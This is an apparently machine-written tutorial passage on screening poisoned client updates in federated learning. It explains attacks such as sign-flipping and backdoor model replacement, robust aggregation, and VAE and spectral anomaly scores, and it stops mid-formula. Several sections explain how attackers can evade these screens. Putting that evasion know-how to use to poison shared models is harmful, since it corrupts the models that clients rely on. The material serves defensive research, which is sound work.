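# Variational autoencoders and spectral anomaly detection as defences in federated learning

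## Federated learning, poisoned updates and the job of a screen

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. A central server sends the current model to clients, which may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends back only the result, and the server combines the results into a new model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues named the method and introduced its standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They wanted Google to learn from what people type and photograph without collecting that data. In *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024), Li, Guo and colleagues list Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's Siri and a reinsurance risk-prediction service from the Chinese bank WeBank among the systems in use.

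The server never inspects a client's data or training, so a malicious client can send any update it likes. A screen is a procedure on the server that scores each incoming update and excludes suspicious ones before the rest are combined. One kind of screen uses a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce normal updates and reproduces abnormal ones badly. Another, the spectral filter, finds the direction in which a round's updates differ most and removes the outliers along it.

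### One round of federated averaging

The algorithm of McMahan and colleagues, federated averaging or FedAvg, works in rounds. At the start of round $t$ the server draws a random subset of the clients and sends them the current weights $w_t$. Client $k$, which holds $n_k$ training examples, makes a few passes of gradient descent over its own data and arrives at new weights $w_{t+1}^k$. The server then takes a weighted average:

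$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Here $n$ is the total number of examples the participating clients hold. Adding the weighted average of the clients' *changes*, $w_{t+1}^k - w_t$, to the old weights gives the same result. Papers use "update" for both the change and the new weights. This is usually harmless, but the difference matters for some of the attacks below.

In an example with three clients holding 100 examples each, each client's update counts for one third of the average. For a single weight of the model, two honest clients report changes of +1.0 and +1.2. The third client is malicious and wants the weight to change by −5, so it sends 3 × (−5) − 2.2 = −17.2, which makes the average exactly −5. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved more generally that if the server uses any fixed linear combination of the updates,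 one Byzantine client (one that may behave arbitrarily) can force any result. Their proof assumes that the attacker knows what the others sent, but an attacker without that knowledge can still do a lot of damage. A blind guess of −10 would have changed the weight by −2.6, although both honest clients reported increases.

### Why honest updates look unusual

In that example the bad update is easy to spot because the two honest ones nearly agree. Updates from real clients agree much less, because their data is *non-IID*, meaning that it is not drawn independently from one common distribution. One person's photographs, for example, are not a fair sample of everybody's, and some people take far more of them than others. *FL-CLEANER* (Ben Ghali, Coatrieux and Bellafqira, 2025) distinguishes four ways in which clients' data can differ: the mix of classes (label skew), how the same class looks (feature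 skew), quality and quantity.

Feature and quality differences are hard to simulate, so most experiments simulate only the other two. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) noted that synthetic tests mostly split an existing dataset by label, and called the nature of real unevenness an open question. One common method is to sort MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, by digit, cut it into 200 shards of 300 images and give each client two shards, so that most clients hold only two digits. Another is to split each class among the clients in random proportions drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, where a smaller value of the parameter α makes the shares more uneven.

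A client whose data contains only 3s and 8s pushes the model towards predicting 3 or 8 for every digit, while an equally honest client with 1s and 7s pushes it in a different direction. *Coward* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured how far such differences can mislead a server. The experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 100 clients, α = 0.3 and ten clients drawn per round. One client was planting a backdoor. Its updates were slightly shorter than those of most honest clients, and in a two-dimensional projection they lay in the middle of the group. The clients that detection methods wrongly flagged tended to have large and variable updates. This is one attacker with one kind of trigger, so it hardly proves that every attack is so well hidden, but it does show that a server cannot assume the most unusual update is the malicious one.

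### The basic attacks

An untargeted attack aims to lower the model's accuracy in general. A backdoor attack aims to make the model misbehave on inputs of the attacker's choosing and to leave everything else intact. Five attacks recur in experiments on screens:

- Sign-flipping: the client trains honestly and then multiplies its update by −ξ, so that the server steps uphill on the loss. With ξ = 1 the update keeps its length, and a defence that only limits length lets it through.
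- Additive noise: the client adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to its update. In a variant that *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) describes, the client sends nothing but noise.
- Same-value: the client sends one constant c in every coordinate.
- Scaling: the client trains honestly and multiplies the result by some a > 1.
- Backdoor with model replacement: the client trains a model that contains the backdoor and enlarges its update enough to survive the averaging.

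An attack's strength settings matter as much as its name. Ben Ghali and colleagues chose ξ = 1, σ = 0.1, c = 0.01 and a = 10 to keep the malicious updates fairly close to honest ones, and found that these still wreck an undefended model. The effect of negating an update also depends on whether "update" means the change or the full weights. Negating the *change* undoes one step of training, whereas negating the full *weights* sends the server the whole model with its signs flipped, which is usually a much larger change and easier to notice. Even so, a good score against the cruder attacks is weak evidence that a screen works. Li, Guo and colleagues note in their survey that reversed or randomly replaced updates inevitably lie far from honest ones, and that existing defences can find them.

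Model replacement needs a little more explanation. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, start from the observation that honest changes roughly cancel out once the model has nearly converged. Suppose the current model is $G$ and the attacker wants the server to end up with a backdoored model $X$. It sends

$$\tilde{L} = G + \gamma\,(X - G)$$

with γ equal to one over its share in the average. In the three-client example γ would be 3; in their experiments it was 100. One malicious client, drawn in one round, was enough to make a CIFAR-10 classifier label certain cars (green ones, for instance) as birds almost every time, with no loss of accuracy on the main task. The backdoor then faded slowly as honest training went on. On a word-prediction task with 80,000 clients, 8 attackers achieved what took 400 attackers who could only poison their training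 data.

The enlarged update also makes model replacement easy to detect, according to Li, Gu and colleagues. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes the method as highly effective but less realistic in practical systems. An attacker who knows the defence can limit the update's size, which is a much harder test for the defence.

### Krum, the geometric median and the trimmed mean

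Robust aggregation, the older defence, keeps every client and replaces the average of their updates with a statistic that a minority of clients cannot shift much. Screens are usually compared with three versions of it.

Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, use the geometric median, the point $y$ that minimises the total distance $\sum_i \lVert y - y_i\rVert$ to the updates $y_i$. (Squaring the distances would give back the plain average. Without the square, a remote point pulls no harder than a near one.) If all but a fraction α of the updates lie within a distance $r$ of some centre, the geometric median lies within

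$$\frac{2(1-\alpha)}{1-2\alpha}\, r$$

of that centre, wherever the others are. With 30% bad updates the bound is 3.5$r$, with 45% it is 11$r$, and at one half it disappears.

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses the trimmed mean and the coordinate-wise median. The trimmed mean treats each model weight separately. It drops a fraction β of the reported values at each end, the largest and the smallest, and averages the rest. In the three-client example, dropping one value at each end leaves +1.0.

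Krum, from Blanchard and colleagues, selects a single client's update. With $n$ updates and at most $f$ attackers, it adds up each update's squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours and picks the update with the smallest sum. It must count only the nearest neighbours because otherwise some attackers could send remote vectors to shift the centre of the whole set, and an accomplice could submit an update at the new centre and be selected. Krum's guarantee requires $2f+2<n$, so even one attacker requires at least five clients, and the example with three is too small.

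All three do badly when honest clients disagree. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, give a toy case in which about half the clients hold the value +1 and the rest −1. The true mean is about 0, but Krum and both medians return +1 or −1. The authors then trained on a version of MNIST with some digits much rarer than others, using 20 clients and *no attackers at all*:

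| Aggregation rule | Test accuracy, IID data | Test accuracy, non-IID data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.79% | 98.75% |
| Krum | 97.95% | 89.90% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.72% | 80.36% |
| Geometric median | 98.62% | 82.60% |

The robust rules had learned the common digits and largely ignored the rest. A fourth rule, which clips each update's distance from a reference point, kept 98.78% accuracy. The same paper also proposes averaging small random groups of updates before applying the robust rule, which makes the inputs more alike but lets each attacker spoil a whole group. Still, a screen that beats plain Krum or a plain median on uneven data has beaten rules that were already losing accuracy without any attack.

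### Tolerating bad updates and detecting them

Robust aggregation limits the influence of bad updates without identifying who sent them. A screen tries to identify bad updates, drop them entirely and average the rest as usual. In *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning* (2020), Li, Cheng and colleagues, who introduced the autoencoder approach to federated learning, use a simple linear model to argue for detection. In that model, the expected damage is proportional to the attackers' share of the total weight, so setting that share to zero removes the damage. They add that a small disturbance does little harm, so an attacker who wants to do serious damage has to send a conspicuous update.

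The first half of the argument is hard to dispute, but the second half seems too strong. Yin and colleagues observe that malicious values can be moderate enough to be difficult to detect and still reduce accuracy considerably. A backdoor doesn't need to degrade the model broadly, and the inconspicuous client in the CIFAR-10 measurements above was planting one. Karimireddy and colleagues go further with an attack in which every malicious client copies one honest client's update. No screen can distinguish the copy from the original by its content, yet with 5 attackers among 25 clients, the copying reduced Krum to 37% accuracy on uneven data, while plain averaging kept 93%.

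A screen can also miss an attacker or reject an honest client. Since the server averages whatever passes the screen, a single large malicious update that gets through does as much damage as it would with no defence. Ben Ghali and colleagues therefore count a screen as successful against untargeted attacks only if it catches every attacker. If the screen drops the only client with examples of a rare disease because it looks unusual, the model never learns the disease. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that screening conflicts with the purpose of federated learning, which is to draw on unusual data, and that the server should therefore accept models that diverge sharply from the current one.

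### Measuring a screen

A screen's *recall* is the share of malicious updates it excludes, and its *false positive rate* is the share of honest updates it excludes. If 30 of 100 updates are malicious and the screen excludes 28 of them along with 7 honest ones, its recall is 28/30, or 93%, and its false positive rate is 7/70, or 10%.

Many papers also report F1, which combines recall with *precision*, the share of excluded updates that really were malicious (here 28/35, or 80%):

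$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

This gives an F1 of 0.86, but F1 depends on how common attackers are. With 2 attackers per 100 clients instead of 30, the same recall and false positive rate would give an F1 of about 0.27, because the wrongly excluded clients would far outnumber the attackers. F1 scores from experiments with different shares of attackers are therefore not comparable.

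The usual measure for backdoors is the *attack success rate*, the share of test inputs carrying the trigger that the final model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. It means little without the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. In one of Ben Ghali and colleagues' MNIST experiments, the clustering defence FLAME reduced the attack success rate to 0.0%, but the model's accuracy was 9.8%, about the same as guessing among ten digits. A failed attack can also score above zero. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested a pixel pattern meant to make the model classify every image as a "bird", a completely failed attack still scored 10% because a tenth of the test images were birds.

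Papers are also hard to compare because researchers test their methods differently. In their survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers use different datasets, data splits, attack settings and metrics, which makes it hard to assess the methods or judge their relevance in practice.

### What a screen takes for granted

A screen works only if the server is honest and can read each client's update separately. Some federated systems deliberately encrypt updates so that the server can read only their sum.

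Most screens also assume that most clients are honest. A method that judges updates only by comparing them with each other needs this assumption to decide which of two groups is honest, so Ben Ghali and colleagues limit their attacker to fewer than half of the clients. A detector that has learned beforehand what normal updates look like depends less on an honest majority, and Li, Cheng and colleagues tested theirs with 50 attackers among 100 clients. *FedGuard* (2025) is unusual because it is built for malicious majorities. It detects bias in a client's training using membership inference, a technique for working out whether a model has trained on a given example.

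Honest clients must be a majority in each round's draw, which is a stricter requirement than a majority overall. If 30 of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws ten at random, five or more of the ten will be attackers about one time in seven. Over a hundred rounds, roughly fourteen will lack an honest majority, and a single such round can ruin the model.

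## How a variational autoencoder and a spectral method score an update

The variational autoencoder (VAE) and the spectral filter each reduce an update, a vector with one coordinate per model weight, to a score that should be high for malicious clients and low for honest ones. Both methods are closely related to principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, but they use those directions in opposite ways.

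### Encoding and decoding an update

A plain autoencoder consists of two neural networks. The encoder turns an input $x$ into a short list of numbers, the latent code $z$, and the decoder turns $z$ back into a vector $\hat{x}$ of the original size. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the reconstruction error $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2$. Because $z$ usually has far fewer coordinates than $x$, the networks can't copy the input and have to exploit regularities in the training data. An input without those regularities tends to have a larger reconstruction error, which is why, according to Ben Ghali and colleagues, autoencoders are useful for detecting anomalies.

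In a VAE the code is a probability distribution. Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, describe the standard version, in which the encoder reads $x$ and outputs a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for each latent dimension $i$. These define a Gaussian distribution over codes:

$$q(z\mid x) = \mathcal{N}\big(\mu,\ \mathrm{diag}(\sigma^2)\big)$$

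The decoder works on one concrete code at a time, so the VAE draws one:

$$z = \mu + \sigma\odot\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. If the encoder outputs a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 for some dimension, and the random number ε is 1, the code in that dimension is 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.7.

Writing the draw in this form is called the *reparameterisation trick*. Gradient descent needs the derivative of the loss with respect to μ and σ, but ordinary backpropagation cannot pass through a number drawn directly from $q$. In this form, all the randomness comes from ε, which doesn't depend on the network, so $z$ is an ordinary function of μ and σ. Its derivative is 1 with respect to μ and ε with respect to σ. Backpropagation can then train the encoder and decoder together.

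The decoder also outputs a distribution, $p(x\mid z)$. For continuous data such as weight changes, this is usually a Gaussian with mean $f(z)$ and variance $s^2$. The mean $f(z)$ serves as the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.

In a conditional VAE (CVAE), both the encoder and the decoder receive a label along with their usual input. The label can be the training round number, for instance, which is useful because a normal update in round 3 may look quite different from one in round 300.

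### The evidence lower bound

A good model of normal updates gives them a high probability $p(x)$. This probability is the average of $p(x\mid z)$ over every possible code $z$, weighted by a fixed *prior* distribution $p(z)$, usually a standard Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in each dimension. No formula exists for this average when the decoder is a neural network.

Kingma and Welling get round the problem with an identity. For any code $z$, $p(x) = p(x,z)/p(z\mid x)$. Taking logarithms, inserting $q(z\mid x)$ above and below the fraction line, and averaging over codes drawn from $q$ gives

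$$\log p(x) = \mathbb{E}_q\left[\log\frac{p(x,z)}{q(z\mid x)}\right] + D_{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\Vert\,p(z\mid x)\big)$$

The last term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. It is never negative, so the first term cannot exceed $\log p(x)$. VAE training maximises the first term, which is called the *evidence lower bound* (ELBO). Raising the ELBO makes the data more probable under the model, brings the encoder's distribution closer to the true distribution of codes for $x$, or both.

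Since $p(x,z)=p(x\mid z)\,p(z)$, the bound splits into two terms that are easier to interpret:

$$\text{ELBO} = \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(x\mid z)\big] - D_{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\Vert\,p(z)\big)$$

With a Gaussian decoder the first term is $-\frac{1}{2s^2}\,\mathbb{E}_q\lVert x-f(z)\rVert^2$ plus a constant that depends only on $s$. It rewards accurate reconstruction. The second term penalises codes that differ from the prior, and with Gaussians it has a simple formula:

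$$D_{KL} = \tfrac12\sum_i\big(\mu_i^2+\sigma_i^2-1-\log\sigma_i^2\big)$$

The dimension with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2 adds a penalty of about 1.25. A dimension with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 adds no penalty, but it carries no information about $x$ because its distribution is the same for every input. A VAE therefore uses a latent dimension only if doing so improves reconstruction by more than the penalty.

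The decoder variance $s^2$ sets the weight of the KL term relative to the squared error. Multiplying the bound by $-2s^2$ shows that training minimises the squared error plus $2s^2$ times the KL term. Kingma and Welling count it as an advantage that the bound determines the penalty, because other regularised autoencoders need its weight to be tuned. That's true once $s^2$ is fixed, but somebody still has to choose $s^2$ or let the network learn it. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) report in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* that many public implementations leave it at 1.

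### Reconstruction error and reconstruction probability

The simplest score from a trained VAE is the reconstruction error $\lVert x-f(z)\rVert^2$. It treats all coordinates alike, which is a weakness if some weights vary a lot between honest clients and others hardly at all.

An and Cho (2015), in *Variational Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection using Reconstruction Probability*, proposed an alternative. Their decoder outputs a variance $s_j^2$ for each coordinate $j$ as well as a mean. To score an input, they draw several codes from the encoder's distribution, decode each into a mean and a variance, and work out how probable the original input is under each result. The average is the *reconstruction probability*, an estimate of the first term of the ELBO, and a low value marks an anomaly. (One sentence in the paper has this the wrong way round, but the algorithm flags low values.) For a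 single code, the negative logarithm is

$$-\log p(x\mid z) = \sum_j\left[\frac{(x_j-f_j(z))^2}{2s_j^2} + \tfrac12\log(2\pi s_j^2)\right]$$

An error of 0.3 adds 4.5 to the first part of this sum in a coordinate where $s_j$ is 0.1, but 0.045 where $s_j$ is 1. If all the variances are equal and fixed, the formula is the squared error, rescaled and shifted, so both scores rank updates in the same order. The reconstruction probability is therefore worth using only if the decoder has learned useful variances.

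An and Cho also argue that a cutoff on a probability is objective, since 1% means the same for any data. This seems wrong for continuous inputs, because the Gaussian formula gives a probability *density*, which changes with the units and can exceed 1. In their experiments, they chose the cutoff based on F1 scores on validation data, much as one would for a reconstruction error.

In one experiment, they left out each MNIST digit in turn, trained on the other nine and treated the missing digit as the anomaly. They measured AUC, the chance that a random anomaly gets a more suspicious score than a random normal image. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

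| Missing digit | VAE, reconstruction probability | Autoencoder, reconstruction error | PCA, reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.917 | 0.825 | 0.785 |
| 2 | 0.921 | 0.874 | 0.798 |
| 8 | 0.895 | 0.869 | 0.493 |
| 9 | 0.545 | 0.548 | 0.410 |
| 1 | 0.136 | 0.135 | 0.205 |

The VAE did better than the autoencoder on nine of the ten digits, though for the digit 1 the difference was 0.001. The two networks also differed in architecture and training, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from the new score. On a second dataset, of network intrusions, the VAE and the autoencoder were within 0.004 of each other on three of the four attack types when trained only on normal traffic.

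Every method scored the digit 1 as more normal than the digits in the training data. A 1 is little more than a vertical stroke, and An and Cho suggest that the VAE had learned vertical strokes from digits such as 4, 7 and 9. A low reconstruction error means that the network can build the input from parts it has learned, even if the training set contained nothing like that input. The training objective does little to prevent this. Kingma and Welling point out that if a VAE can't fit its data perfectly, the objective heavily penalises it for giving real data a low probability but only slightly for giving some probability to things that never occur.

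### Posterior collapse

A VAE sometimes stops using some or all of its latent dimensions, which is called *posterior collapse*. The encoder's distribution in such a dimension is almost identical to the prior for every input, so the dimension gives the decoder no useful information. Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes (2026), in *Unifying Latent Collapse Metrics*, distinguish total collapse, which affects every dimension, from the more common partial collapse, which affects only a few. Partial collapse is often harmless, because a network with more latent dimensions than its data require can do without the extra ones. In total collapse, the decoder's output no longer depends on the input, so the VAE is no longer useful as an autoencoder.

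Collapse is easy to measure. Lucas and colleagues call a dimension collapsed if its KL term is below 0.01 for at least 99% of inputs. Another common test is whether the variance of the encoder's mean $\mu_i$ across the data is below 0.01. Clapham and colleagues compared this variance test with a new entropy-based test in 180 trained models, and the two disagreed on fewer than 1% of dimensions. They also found that a classifier could often still read the class label from the tiny variations in a collapsed dimension. This matters mainly to someone who rescales and clusters the codes, since variations that small would hardly change a reconstruction score.

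Researchers disagree about the cause. Kingma and Welling attribute it to the start of training, when the decoder is still poor, the codes bring little benefit, and copying the prior is the easiest way to improve the objective. The network can then get stuck copying the prior. The two remedies they list are KL annealing, which gradually raises the weight of the KL term from 0 to 1, and free bits, which removes the incentive to push the KL term below a set minimum. *λ-VAE* (2026) compares gradients in each dimension and finds that a dimension collapses when the KL term's gradient overwhelms the reconstruction gradient.

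Lucas and colleagues argue that the KL term isn't the whole story. They analysed a VAE with purely linear networks, for which the mathematics is exact, and found that the same collapse occurs without the lower bound, when one maximises $\log p(x)$ itself. The culprit is a decoder variance $s^2$ that is too large, because the model can then explain differences between inputs as noise. They went on to train nonlinear VAEs with 200 latent dimensions on MNIST and found that the share of collapsed dimensions depended heavily on $s^2$:

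| Decoder variance $s^2$ | Collapsed, $s^2$ fixed | Collapsed, $s^2$ learned from this starting value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.9% | 73.8% |
| 1 | 27.4% | 47.9% |
| 0.1 | 3.3% | 29.3% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 23.0% |

Learning $s^2$ helped when the starting value was far too high, but did not fully correct for it. The learned variance ended between 1.18 and 1.32 from every starting value in the table, yet the run that started at 10 still lost nearly three quarters of its dimensions. The experiments also cast some doubt on annealing, since the dimensions typically collapsed again once the KL term returned to full weight.

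Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, derive an approximate rule that total collapse happens when $s^2$ exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix. This eigenvalue is the variance of the data along its most variable direction. In a test on synthetic data where it was 1, the KL term fell to zero as $s^2$ reached 1.

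Because weight changes are often small, this rule can predict total collapse for a screen that uses the common default $s^2=1$. Suppose the input is a sample of 1,000 weights, and each weight's change has a standard deviation of 0.01 across honest clients. The total variance is then 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1. The largest eigenvalue cannot exceed this total, so it is well below $s^2$. Rescaling the inputs or using a much smaller $s^2$ avoids the collapse.

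A collapsed VAE would still produce scores. In the collapsed solution that Li, Zhang and colleagues describe, the decoder outputs the mean of the training data whatever the input, so the reconstruction error is the squared distance from that mean. This screen would catch grossly enlarged updates, and its developer might never notice that the network contributes nothing. The developer can guard against this with little effort by checking the KL term for each dimension, or just by checking that different inputs give different reconstructions.

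### PCA, the linear autoencoder and the linear VAE

PCA subtracts the mean from a set of points and computes the eigenvectors of their covariance matrix. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the direction of greatest variance, and each later one is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. The first $k$ eigenvectors span a $k$-dimensional subspace. PCA reconstructs a point by projecting it onto that subspace, and the reconstruction error is the squared distance between the point and its projection.

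A linear autoencoder, with $k$ hidden units and no nonlinear functions, learns to do the same. Bourlard and Kamp showed in 1988 that the best such network recovers the principal subspace. *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis* (Baldi and Hornik, 1989) shows that the error has essentially one minimum, the projection onto the top $k$ eigenvectors, and that every other stationary point is a saddle, where the error can still be reduced. It also shows that when the network receives an input it has never seen, which is the case that matters for a screen, the distortion is exactly the input's distance from the learned subspace.

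However, the individual hidden units need not match individual principal components, because multiplying the encoder by any invertible matrix and the decoder by its inverse leaves the output unchanged. Baldi and Hornik thought this was why earlier simulations had not revealed the link with PCA.

The linear VAE corresponds to a probabilistic version of PCA that Tipping and Bishop published in 1999. That model generates data by drawing a code $z$ from a standard Gaussian, applying a linear map and adding noise of variance $s^2$ in every direction. As $s^2$ approaches zero, the model becomes ordinary PCA, a result that Kingma and Welling credit to Roweis (1998). Lucas and colleagues proved that the best linear VAE is identical to the best probabilistic PCA model. They also proved that it recovers the principal components themselves when the eigenvalues are distinct, whereas the linear autoencoder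 recovers only the subspace they span. The difference arises because the VAE encoder's covariance matrix is diagonal. The encoder can therefore match the true distribution of codes only if the decoder's columns are at right angles, which rules out arbitrary mixing of the components.

Unlike PCA, the linear VAE shrinks its reconstructions towards the mean, which affects the scores. The formulas of Lucas and colleagues imply that, along a component with variance λ, the reconstruction keeps only a fraction $1-s^2/\lambda$ of the input's distance from the mean. An input far from the mean therefore has some reconstruction error even if it lies exactly in the learned subspace.

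Nonlinear autoencoders learn a curved surface instead of a flat subspace, so the exact theorems for the flat case no longer apply. As a first approximation, it is still fair to think of the score as the distance from an update to the learned surface.

### The spectral score

A spectral filter applies PCA to the round it is screening, attackers included. Let $u_1,\dots,u_n$ be the updates in the round and $\bar{u}$ their mean. Subtract the mean from each update and stack the results as the rows of a matrix $C$. For any direction, given by a vector $v$ of length 1, the scatter of the updates along it is

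$$\sum_{i=1}^n\big((u_i-\bar{u})\cdot v\big)^2 = \lVert Cv\rVert^2 = v^\top C^\top C\,v$$

The direction with the most scatter maximises this expression subject to $\lVert v\rVert=1$. Setting the derivative of the constrained problem to zero gives $C^\top C\,v=\lambda v$, so $v$ must be an eigenvector of $C^\top C$. The scatter along it is then λ, and the best choice is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. This vector is also known as the top right singular vector of $C$. Each update's score is its own contribution to the scatter:

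$$\text{score}(u_i) = \big((u_i-\bar{u})\cdot v\big)^2$$

Squaring gives the same score for $v$ and $-v$. The scores add up to λ, so a client with a high score accounts for a large share of the round's main disagreement.

Why should that client be malicious? Suppose that $h$ honest clients take part and $m$ attackers all send the same vector, at a distance $D$ from the honest mean. A short calculation shows that the attackers add

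$$\frac{m\,h}{m+h}\,D^2$$

to the scatter in their direction. If this outweighs the honest clients' own disagreements, $v$ turns towards the attackers. When the honest updates don't vary in that direction at all, each attacker scores $\left(\frac{h}{m+h}\right)^2D^2$ and each honest client $\left(\frac{m}{m+h}\right)^2D^2$. A larger group of attackers is easier to see up to a point, since it turns $v$ more strongly. But it also drags the mean towards itself, and when the attackers make up half of the round the two scores are equal. Beyond half, the honest clients get the higher score.

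### Three meanings of "spectral"

In linear algebra, the spectrum of a matrix is its set of eigenvalues, and a spectral filter is spectral in this sense. The anomaly detection literature uses the word more loosely. An and Cho describe spectral anomaly detection as any method that embeds data in a low-dimensional space where normal and abnormal data should separate, maps the data back to the original space and scores it by its reconstruction error. PCA fits this description, and so do autoencoders, even when they compute no eigenvalues.

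Li, Cheng and colleagues called their VAE screen "spectral" because it embeds updates in a low-dimensional latent space, following the usage in a 2009 survey of anomaly detection by Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar. The word can also refer to frequencies. *Wavelet Scattering Transform and Fourier Representation for Offline Detection of Malicious Clients* (Licciardi, Leo and Carbone, 2026) presents WAFFLE, a detector that summarises each client's data by Fourier or wavelet features before training begins.

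Because of this ambiguity, a reader can wrongly apply one method's result to another. For example, the calculation with $m$ attackers and $h$ honest clients applies to a spectral filter but not to a VAE trained beforehand on clean updates.

### The two scores on the same updates

The two scores behave differently even in an example with only two weights. Eight clients send honest updates that lie on the x-axis, two each at x = 2, −2, 1 and −1. The reconstruction screen was trained on earlier normal updates that varied only along this axis, so its score is the squared distance from the axis, as for PCA or a linear autoencoder. The spectral filter computes its direction from the current round's updates, without prior training.

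| Attackers | Reconstruction error, attackers | Reconstruction error, honest | Spectral score, attackers | Spectral score, honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) One at (0, 4) | 16 | 0 | 0 | 1 or 4 |
| (b) Two at (0, 4) | 16 | 0 | 10.24 | 0.64 |
| (c) One at (9, 0) | 0 | 0 | 64 | at most 9 |

In case (a) the attacker is 4 units off the axis. The reconstruction screen catches it easily, but the spectral filter misses it. The honest clients produce a scatter of 20 along the x-axis, and the attacker produces only 14.2 (8/9 of 16) along the y-axis, so the top direction is still the x-axis. The attacker's projection on that axis equals the mean, so it scores 0, the lowest in the round. A filter that removed the highest scorers would remove honest clients.

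A second attacker at the same point raises the y-scatter to 25.6 and turns the top direction to the y-axis, so the attackers now score 16 times as much as the honest clients. The reconstruction errors stay the same, because the learned axis doesn't depend on who else takes part in the round. A single attacker could also have turned the top direction by moving out to about 4.75 or further.

Case (c) is the reverse of (a). The attacker's update points in a normal direction but is far too long, as in the scaling attack. It lies exactly on the learned axis, so its reconstruction error is 0. The spectral filter gives it a score of 64. The highest honest score is 9, for the update at x = −2, because the attacker has pulled the mean to x = 1.

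In general, a reconstruction score flags updates that the learned subspace cannot represent, whereas a spectral filter flags those that contribute most to the current round's variation. An attacker can evade a reconstruction score used alone by staying within the learned subspace. To evade the spectral filter, the attacker must keep their update's deviation small compared with the differences among honest clients' updates, which is easier when those clients' data is uneven.

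A real VAE would do somewhat better in case (c) than the table suggests. The honest updates have a variance of 20/8 = 2.5 along the axis, so a linear VAE with $s^2=0.5$ keeps 80% of each update's distance from the mean. The attacker at (9, 0) is reconstructed as (7.2, 0), an error of 3.24, compared with at most 0.16 for the honest clients. The KL term separates them even more clearly, at about 13 for the attacker and at most about 1 for anyone else, because the attacker's code lies far outside the prior. Screens based on reconstruction error or reconstruction probability don't use that term. How much of this carries over to a nonlinear VAE depends on how its networks behave far from their training data, for which no such formula exists.

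If the same VAE had $s^2$ above 2.5, it would collapse and reconstruct every update as (0, 0). It would still catch the attackers in all three cases, with errors of 16 or 81 against at most 4 for honest clients, because the honest updates here are short. But two honest clients at x = 5 and x = −5 would each score 25, more than the attacker at (0, 4), even though they lie on the axis that a working VAE would have learned.

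Even a working VAE would give an honest client at (0, 4) the same high reconstruction error as the attacker. Ben Ghali and colleagues report that FedCAM, their earlier CVAE screen, had this problem on non-IID data, where the honest clients with the most distinctive data often had errors similar to the attackers'.

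## Building the basic VAE screen

*Abnormal Client Behavior Detection in Federated Learning* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first autoencoder screen for federated learning. The server ran a plain autoencoder, not a variational one, and used its reconstruction error to set each client's weight in the average. A few months later, the same five researchers replaced it with a VAE, changed the training data and added backdoors to the tests. In later papers' comparisons, "the VAE method" usually refers to this 2020 version.

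### The plain autoencoder of 2019

The task was to classify images from FEMNIST, a collection of about 800,000 handwritten letters and digits in 62 classes, with each character labelled by writer. Each of the 3,500 writers acted as one client, so clients differed naturally in handwriting and amount of data. The shared model was a small image classifier with two convolutional layers, a fully connected layer of 1,024 units and an output layer. The server trained the autoencoder on weights that clients had sent in earlier rounds, then used it to score newly submitted weights.

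An autoencoder that reads every weight of the classifier would be enormous. With a million weights as input, a first hidden layer of only 64 units would already need 64 million weights of its own. Li and colleagues therefore gave the autoencoder a *surrogate vector*, a short vector that stands in for the whole update. They drew 3,000 weights at random from the last convolutional layer, which has 3 × 3 × 32 × 32 = 9,216 of them. The autoencoder's hidden layers had 64, 32, 32 and 64 units. (The sampled positions have to be the same for every client, because each input unit learns the normal range of one particular weight.)

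Random sampling loses almost nothing for some attacks. Suppose the server samples 3,000 weights from across a model with a million. If an attacker adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every weight, the noise contributes about 3,000σ² to the squared length of the surrogate, and this figure varies by only about 2.6% from one sample to the next. Random sampling is much worse at catching an attacker who changes a few weights. If the attacker alters 100, the chance that the sample contains none of them is about 0.997¹⁰⁰, or 74%. If the server samples from only one layer, the autoencoder also misses changes confined to the other layers.

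The server turns the reconstruction errors into weights for the average in two steps. Client $k$'s *anomaly score* compares its error with the smallest error in the round:

$$A^k = \frac{1+\mathrm{Err}(w^k)}{1+\min_j \mathrm{Err}(w^j)}$$

Its *credit score* then replaces the usual share $n_k/n$ in federated averaging:

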